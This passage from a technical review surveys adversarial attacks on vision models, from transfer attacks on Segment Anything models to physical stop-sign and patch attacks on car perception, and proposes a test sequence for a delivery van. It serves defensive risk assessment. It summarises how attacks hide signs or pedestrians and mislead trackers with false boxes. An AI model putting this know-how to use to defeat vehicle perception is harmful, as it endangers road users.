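Part of this small lead may come from extra computation. VeSCA takes ten steps for each new vertex, well over 100 in total, while the protocol Qin and colleagues adopt from the 2024 study allows an attack ten steps. They acknowledge that VeSCA takes longer overall, though several graphics cards can work on the simplices in parallel.

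The VeSCA ablation also suggests a way to improve transfer with fewer images. Adding the pull towards natural photographs raised the error on shadows from 6.3% to 13.2%. Replacing the pull with UMI-GRAT's universal perturbation as the starting point gave an error of 10.8%, although that perturbation required 20,000 images and the pull required 40.

### Transfer between SAM variants

Several public models segment whatever the user clicks, as SAM does, but have a different design. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, computed perturbations on ViT-B, the smallest SAM, and tested them on the larger versions and on four families of variants. Their attack is meant to hide an object no matter where the user clicks within a chosen rectangle. It samples a grid of clicks in the rectangle and randomly alters the image's frequencies before each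 gradient computation.

The random alterations made the attack much stronger. At 8/255, the mIoU of ViT-H, the largest SAM, was 40.8 under the attack without them and 9.3 with them. The table gives the mIoU for the full attack.

| Victim | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, ViT-H | 45.0 | 17.7 | 9.3 | 11.4 |
| HQ-SAM (B) | 51.6 | 21.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| HQ-SAM (L) | 69.3 | 36.3 | 22.6 | 31.5 |
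| HQ-SAM (H) | 71.0 | 42.1 | 29.5 | 37.1 |
| MobileSAM | 72.9 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 58.4 |
| FastSAM (S) | 40.1 | 35.1 | 25.7 | 21.4 |
| FastSAM (X) | 67.5 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 37.8 |
| EfficientSAM (S) | 11.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| EfficientSAM (Ti) | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.1 |

A variant that keeps SAM's encoder passes the same distorted features to its decoder, and a better decoder can't restore information that the encoder has lost. The collapse of HQ-SAM (B) is therefore to be expected, since it has the surrogate's own encoder. Shen and colleagues say only that HQ-SAM and SAM have similar architectures. A redesigned encoder may respond to other patterns, which would explain why MobileSAM kept most of its score. But redesigning the encoder doesn't guarantee robustness, since the smaller FastSAM lost nearly half of its score between 2/255 and 16/255.

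EfficientSAM's scores hardly change when the perturbation budget grows eightfold, so the perturbation is probably not the main reason it looks like the most vulnerable variant. EfficientSAM might, for example, select a different part of the object from the one in the reference mask. The table has no scores on clean images, which would settle this.

FastSAM's results also differ between studies. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, warped each image and then computed a perturbation that moved SAM's features towards those of the warped copy. At 8/255, perturbations computed on the smallest SAM left the largest SAM with an mIoU of 69.0 and FastSAM with 28.8. They suggest that FastSAM is fragile because its developers trained it on only 2% of SA-1B. But even the weakest of the seven attacks they compared left FastSAM at 38.1, so FastSAM may have scored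 poorly on these masks without any attack.

In the same study, an attack that pulled features towards another photograph was more effective than one that only pushed them away from the original, leaving the middle-sized SAM at 70.7 rather than 75.1.

### SAM 2 and SAM 3

SAM 2 follows an object through a video. It stores the user's prompt from the first frame and features from recent frames, and uses both to segment the current frame. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DarkSAM, an attack designed for SAM, lowered SAM's score by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%.

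Zhou and colleagues present this as a failure to transfer, but it is unclear whether they computed the perturbations on SAM or ran the attack again on SAM 2. Another of their tests suggests that transfer isn't the only obstacle. When they optimised a version of DarkSAM directly on SAM 2, the mIoU on one video dataset was still 67.5, compared with 37.0 under their own attack. They attribute SAM 2's resistance partly to its memory, because disturbing a single frame did little unless they also disturbed the features stored from earlier frames. Their attack therefore makes the encoder produce dissimilar features for consecutive frames.

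SAM 3 accepts a phrase such as "car" and segments every match. It multiplies its confidence in each candidate by a "presence" probability, which is the probability that the image contains the concept. If a car has a confidence of 0.9 but the presence probability is 0.3, its final score is 0.27, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so SAM 3 discards it.

Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, trained a single perturbation on 100 images to lower these scores, distort the masks and change the encoder's features. With a limit of 8/255, it reduced SAM 3's average mask AP on new images from 59.4 to 18.7. The same perturbation reduced SAM 3.1's from 45.8 to 13.7, a slightly larger proportional drop. The attack therefore transferred between versions, although SAM 3.1 handles prompts and presence scores in the same way as SAM 3. With a limit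 of 4/255, the attack reduced SAM 3's AP only to 56.7.

Older attacks also varied widely in effectiveness when the researchers optimised them on SAM 3. DarkSAM had no effect on mask AP, while the gradient robust attack from the 2024 study reduced it to 21.8, close to the new attack's result.

### Frozen, lightly tuned and fully tuned encoders

Retraining only the layers after the encoder gives little protection. Wang, Zhang and Yang froze SAM 3's image and text encoders and trained the remaining layers on a mix of clean images and images with their perturbation. Mask AP under the same perturbation rose only from 18.7 to 20.8, compared with 60.6 on clean images. They also computed a new perturbation against the retrained model, and mask AP under that one was 32.3. This higher score isn't evidence of robustness, because an adaptive attack that does less damage than the old one is probably poorly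 optimised.

Xia and colleagues' LoRA and adapter models show that light fine-tuning of the encoder doesn't reliably remove the weakness either. The evidence on full fine-tuning is mixed. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests on DINOv2, full fine-tuning removed most of the vulnerability, while LoRA removed little. But the VeSCA attack removed 70% of the recall of SAM-Road, a fully fine-tuned model. This difference may be partly due to the larger perturbations in the SAM tests.

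SAM-Road also lost a larger share of its score than Grounded SAM, which uses the original encoder and lost 44%. If inherited weights alone determined the damage, Grounded SAM should have lost the larger share. But the two models have different tasks and metrics, and Grounded SAM has a separate component that locates the described objects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

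An evaluator could measure that effect by adapting one SAM encoder to one task in four ways: keeping it frozen, adding LoRA, adding adapters and fine-tuning it fully. All four models would need the same decoder design, training images and perturbed test images. The evaluator would record both the final score and how far the perturbations shift each encoder's features, to show whether a model resists because its encoder has changed or because its new decoder tolerates the distortion. The comparison should be repeated on CT scans and ordinary photographs, because transfer in the 2024 study depended heavily on how close the data was to SAM's training images.

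## Judging the risk to vehicles and robots

The attacks on SAM, like most of the attacks before them, change a digital image file. To use such a perturbation on a vehicle, an attacker has to alter the images after the camera has taken them. Someone without that access has to change the scene, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign, and the stickers must work from many distances and angles. On commercial cars, published sign attacks failed in 28 of 30 test combinations but succeeded every time in the other two. Most of the physical tests used detectors as surrogates, so they are only indirect evidence about perturbations crafted on classifiers.

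### Who can change the image

The table follows a faint whole-image perturbation through the components that turn camera images into driving decisions.

| Stage | What the perturbation must survive | Who could interfere here |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | lens blur, sensor noise, changing light and distance | someone who can touch the lens, but only with a coarse pattern |
| Image processing | colour conversion, compression, resizing | someone who controls the camera's software or its connection |
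| Detector or segmentation network | weights and features unlike the surrogate's | someone who controls software on the vehicle's computer |
| Tracking (linking detections across frames) | a rule that ignores brief errors | an intruder, who could edit the list of objects directly |
| Fusion with radar or lidar, a laser that measures distance | contrary evidence from the other sensor | someone who also attacks that sensor |
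| Planning (choosing speed and path) | braking margins, maps, remembered objects | an intruder, who could change the plan directly |

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* that digital attacks on a vehicle assume the attacker controls the model's input system. Anyone with that much control could also replace the video with a recording of an empty road. The main advantage of a faint perturbation is that a person checking the footage may not notice it.

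The attack must also keep up with the camera, which at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. The ensemble attack by Cai and colleagues is too slow for this, but a fast generator such as UEA or a universal perturbation computed in advance is fast enough. A robot that sends its images to a remote computer gives an attacker more places to intercept them.

A sticker on a camera lens affects every frame, and the attacker doesn't need access to the data. MohajerAnsari and colleagues list one translucent sticker, designed with white-box access, that made a detector miss 42.3% of stop signs in physical tests. Printed patterns must generally be much stronger than digital ones. According to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), attacks on detectors need perturbations large enough for the camera to capture. A digital result at 8/255 therefore can't predict how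 a printed sign will affect a detector.

### The 2017 dispute over stop signs

The dispute began in July 2017 with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, by Lu, Sibai and colleagues. They computed perturbations for 100 stop signs on a YOLO detector and for 30 others on a VGG-16 traffic-sign classifier, so the study includes a direct test of transfer from classifier to detector. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them from two distances and ran the YOLO detector on the photographs. The table gives the percentage of signs detected.

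| Surrogate | Attack | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO detector | None | 65 | 28 |
| YOLO detector | FGSM | 57 | 29 |
| YOLO detector | Iterative FGSM | 29 | 27 |
| YOLO detector | L-BFGS | 34 | 33 |
| Sign classifier | None | 67 | 30 |
| Sign classifier | FGSM | 47 | 7 |
| Sign classifier | Iterative FGSM | 40 | 20 |
| Sign classifier | L-BFGS | 67 | 34 |

Lu and colleagues concluded that distance destroys the perturbations. This fits their results for signs with perturbations built on the detector, which YOLO found about as often as clean signs at 1.5 m. But the FGSM signs built on the classifier did more damage from further away, cutting detections from 30% to 7% (nine signs to two). They attribute this to coarser patterns, which remain visible at a distance. This result doesn't support the paper's title, although the sample is tiny, the perturbation budget was a conspicuous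 51/255, and the detector missed most clean signs at that distance.

Evtimov and colleagues made posters and stickers that fooled sign classifiers in photographs and drive-by videos. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same photographs and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The classifiers had received close crops of the signs, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are often off-centre and include background.

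By December, three of the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), had built signs that did fool a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they optimised a pattern on Faster R-CNN across frames from many videos. The pattern also fooled YOLO when they inserted it digitally. Two of the three printed versions fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally, while the one with the most extreme pattern worked better. Eykholt and colleagues then used YOLOv2 to make a poster that fooled it in 72.5% of outdoor video frames. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors.

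Physical attacks on detectors are therefore possible, but they need strong patterns. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, acknowledges that people would probably notice its altered signs. The October test showed only that one set of signs, made to fool classifiers, failed against detectors. Those signs weren't designed to survive a detector's cropping and resizing.

### Classifier-built signs on a real car

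Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, came closest to using a vehicle to test signs made with image classifiers. They computed perturbations on classifiers of German speed-limit signs while randomly varying the brightness, size and perspective. They then displayed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television, photographed them from several angles and tested the photographs on a different classifier. About 100 signs fooled that classifier in more than 90% of the views where it read the clean sign correctly. The researchers chose the signs to print from this group.

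Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign recognition on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h, and did so on almost every lap. The television test had already removed most candidates, so this is not a raw transfer rate. But an attacker could make the same selection without access to the car, so 40% is a fair measure of what a patient attacker might achieve. The count includes signs that froze the recognition system for about a minute and excludes signs that the car ignored. The attack aimed to make the car read a wrong speed, so its success doesn't show that patterns built using a classifier can hide a pedestrian.

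### What tracking filters out

A tracker typically starts following an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it after a longer gap. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) uses recommended settings of 6 frames to start and 60 to drop, at 30 frames per second. With these settings, an attack must hide an object for two seconds to make the tracker drop it. Jia, Lu and colleagues estimate that this requires the attack to succeed in more than 98% of frames. If success in each frame were independent, a 98% rate would give 60 successes in a row only 30% of the time.

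This requirement is much lower if the pattern is on the object from the start. Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian in a random half of the 45 frames before the vehicle must brake. If the tracker starts only after six detections in a row, it never starts in about 71% of such approaches. Real errors tend to cluster at particular distances and angles, so an evaluator should replay actual video instead of relying on an average rate.

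Jia and colleagues also exploited the tracker with a patch that removes a car's box and adds a false one slightly to the side, which gives the tracker a wrong velocity. After the patch stops working, the tracker keeps following the false path. Three attacked frames were enough for nearly 100% success on 20 driving clips, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the object. The researchers built the patch using the detector under attack. The method needs a false box at a chosen position, and a perturbation made on a classifier offers no direct way to control that position.

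*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) likewise finds that tracking makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. More recently, Huang and colleagues trained their clothing texture on continuous sequences to cause long runs of missed detections. They report that it also works against Sparse4D-v3, a 3D perception system that uses information over time.

### From missed signs to missed stops

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a vehicle run the sign. They printed signs from three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. For each distance range, they measured how often the detector found the sign. A driving simulator then randomly dropped detections to match those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, planner and speed controller.

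None of the attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although their average success rates on the detectors ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. At 30 mph, the simulated vehicle needs about 15 m to stop. At distances of 15 to 20 m, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker registered it in time for the vehicle to stop.

The highest average attack success rate, RP2's 71.2% against YOLOv2, is also misleading. It includes all distances up to 45 m, but YOLOv2 never detected the unaltered stop sign beyond 20 m. By the same calculation, the unaltered sign would have an attack success rate of 66.4%.

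Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the stretch between where the detector first finds the sign and where the vehicle must brake. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, and FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph went from 0% to 100%. The team built these signs using the same detectors it attacked, so the study shows how much focusing on that stretch can help but doesn't measure transfer.

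The original results of zero violations also depend on the vehicle's settings. With gentler braking and a tracker that drops objects after five missed frames, the original FTE sign caused violations in 50% of runs at 35 mph. Published T-shirt patterns caused collisions with pedestrians in 60% to 100% of runs at the same speed. The simulator dropped detections independently, so it probably produced fewer long gaps in detection than a real sign would.

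### Tests on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the same three attacks on four recent cars from popular brands. They computed the patterns on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, without access to the cars' software. With two kinds of sign, there were 30 combinations, and they tested each in three drives at 5 mph in sunshine.

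Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average transfer rate of 51.6% that the original papers reported between research models. Those earlier rates didn't predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

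Three of the cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for only a second. When the researchers hid the sign for a minute and then drove past its position, the car still responded as if it were there. Because a single detection can be enough, this memory makes it harder to hide a real sign from a car and easier to make the car respond to a false one. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign with 90% probability each time succeeds overall in 35% of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign with 20% probability each time succeeds in 89%.

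Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. Their results weaken that explanation, because the one car without the memory resisted all six attacks and both successes were on a car that had it. Poor transfer to the cars' detectors is at least as plausible an explanation.

The 28 failures also offer limited reassurance. No successes in three runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, even if the runs are independent. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 m approach, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, giving it many more chances to detect the sign. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts every car from five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

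### Other sensors and robots

Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the vehicle combines the evidence from both. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the camera in 30% of approaches, and radar independently misses the pedestrian in 10%. If either sensor can trigger braking, the vehicle misses the pedestrian in 3% of approaches. If both must detect the pedestrian before the vehicle brakes, it misses the pedestrian in 37%. The first rule misses fewer hidden objects, but a false detection by either sensor can cause unnecessary braking.

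Radar and lidar can confirm that something solid is ahead, but they can't reliably read a speed limit or a painted lane. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes road markings that led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. A segmentation network that marks the drivable road has a similar weakness, because the road's boundary may be only a change of colour. In such cases, a map can serve as a check. The simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues sent camera detections to the tracker without a second sensor, so it doesn't show how much sensor fusion would help.

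For a slow indoor robot, stopping is often safe, so a false obstacle may only delay it. Each object also stays in view longer, so the robot has more chances to recover from an error. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, may have no separate list of objects for a tracker to check. If such a model uses a frozen public encoder, an attacker could perturb the encoder's features, as Pulfer and colleagues did with DINOv2. Showing that this causes dangerous movements would still require tests on the robot itself.

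### Weighing the two readings

The reasons to think the risk is low are the failed tests and the other options attackers have. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that covering a stop sign with a bag or knocking it over takes less skill than making an adversarial sticker. Vehicles must cope with missing signs anyway. This argument is strong for signs but weaker for pedestrians, because a vehicle can't look them up on a map. It also doesn't apply to an adversarial pattern that people mistake for graffiti and leave in place.

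The risk may be higher because the tests used limited attacks and failures can repeat across a fleet. The commercial tests used one surrogate at a time, but an attacker could combine several and test the patterns on a purchased car. Cars of the same model often run the same software, so a sign that fools one may fool all of them on the same road. In the tests, one car failed every time with two of the signs and the other three cars never failed, so the 6.67% figure is not the chance that any given car will fail.

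The evidence supports treating faint perturbations crafted on classifiers as a low risk when outsiders cannot access the image data. It also supports treating printed patterns as a risk that the developer must measure for each model. Both risks are higher when the developer starts from a publicly available model.

### A test sequence for one vehicle

Consider a delivery van with a top speed of 35 mph, a radar and one camera running at 30 frames per second. Its detector is a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, which the developer fine-tuned from public COCO weights. At gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², the van needs 36 m to stop. If the detector usually finds pedestrians at 60 m, the system has about 1.5 seconds, or 45 frames, in which to start tracking them. An evaluator should demand these tests, cheapest first:

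1. **Access review.** List everyone who could alter an image between camera and detector, including suppliers and anyone who can install updates. A reassuring result is that the detector accepts only authenticated frames and that outsiders can't change its software.
2. **White-box check.** Attack the van's own detector on full-size driving images at 4/255 and 8/255. An ordinary detector should fail badly. If it doesn't, the attack code is probably faulty, and later good results mean little.
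3. **Digital transfer.** Compute long, untargeted attacks on the public COCO detector, an ImageNet ResNet-50, a classifier with another backbone and a balanced ensemble. Count missed pedestrians between 36 and 60 m, with a noise control. It would be reassuring if no attack raised the miss rate more than two or three points above noise.
4. **Tracking.** Replay attacked video and record whether the van is tracking each pedestrian at 36 m. Include false objects as well as hidden ones.
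5. **Simulated driving.** Feed in the recorded sequences of errors, not average rates, at several speeds and braking strengths, with and without radar. Look for no additional collisions in at least 300 approaches, which would put the upper limit near 1%.
6. **Printed patterns.** Optimise patches for the 36–60 m range on the public detector, select the best on a second model, and test them on a closed track with a dummy. With no failures in 60 independent runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5%.

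Suppose that in step 3 the detector misses 6% of pedestrians with noise, 8% with perturbations from the ImageNet classifiers, and 55% with perturbations from the public COCO detector. The COCO result is worrying because an attacker could easily guess which public weights the developer used, and an evaluator who saw only the classifier result would be wrongly reassured. If the simulated van then has no collisions with radar but many without it, its safety depends on the radar, and the evaluator should ask how often radar misses a pedestrian in ordinary use.

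In that case, the evaluator could accept a limited trial at lower speed if the access review and the track tests also found no problems. Approval at 35 mph should wait until the developer has reduced the 55%, for example by adversarial training from a robust backbone, and has repeated steps 2 to 6 on the new weights. Later software updates that change the detector, the tracker or the fusion rule would require repeating the affected tests.
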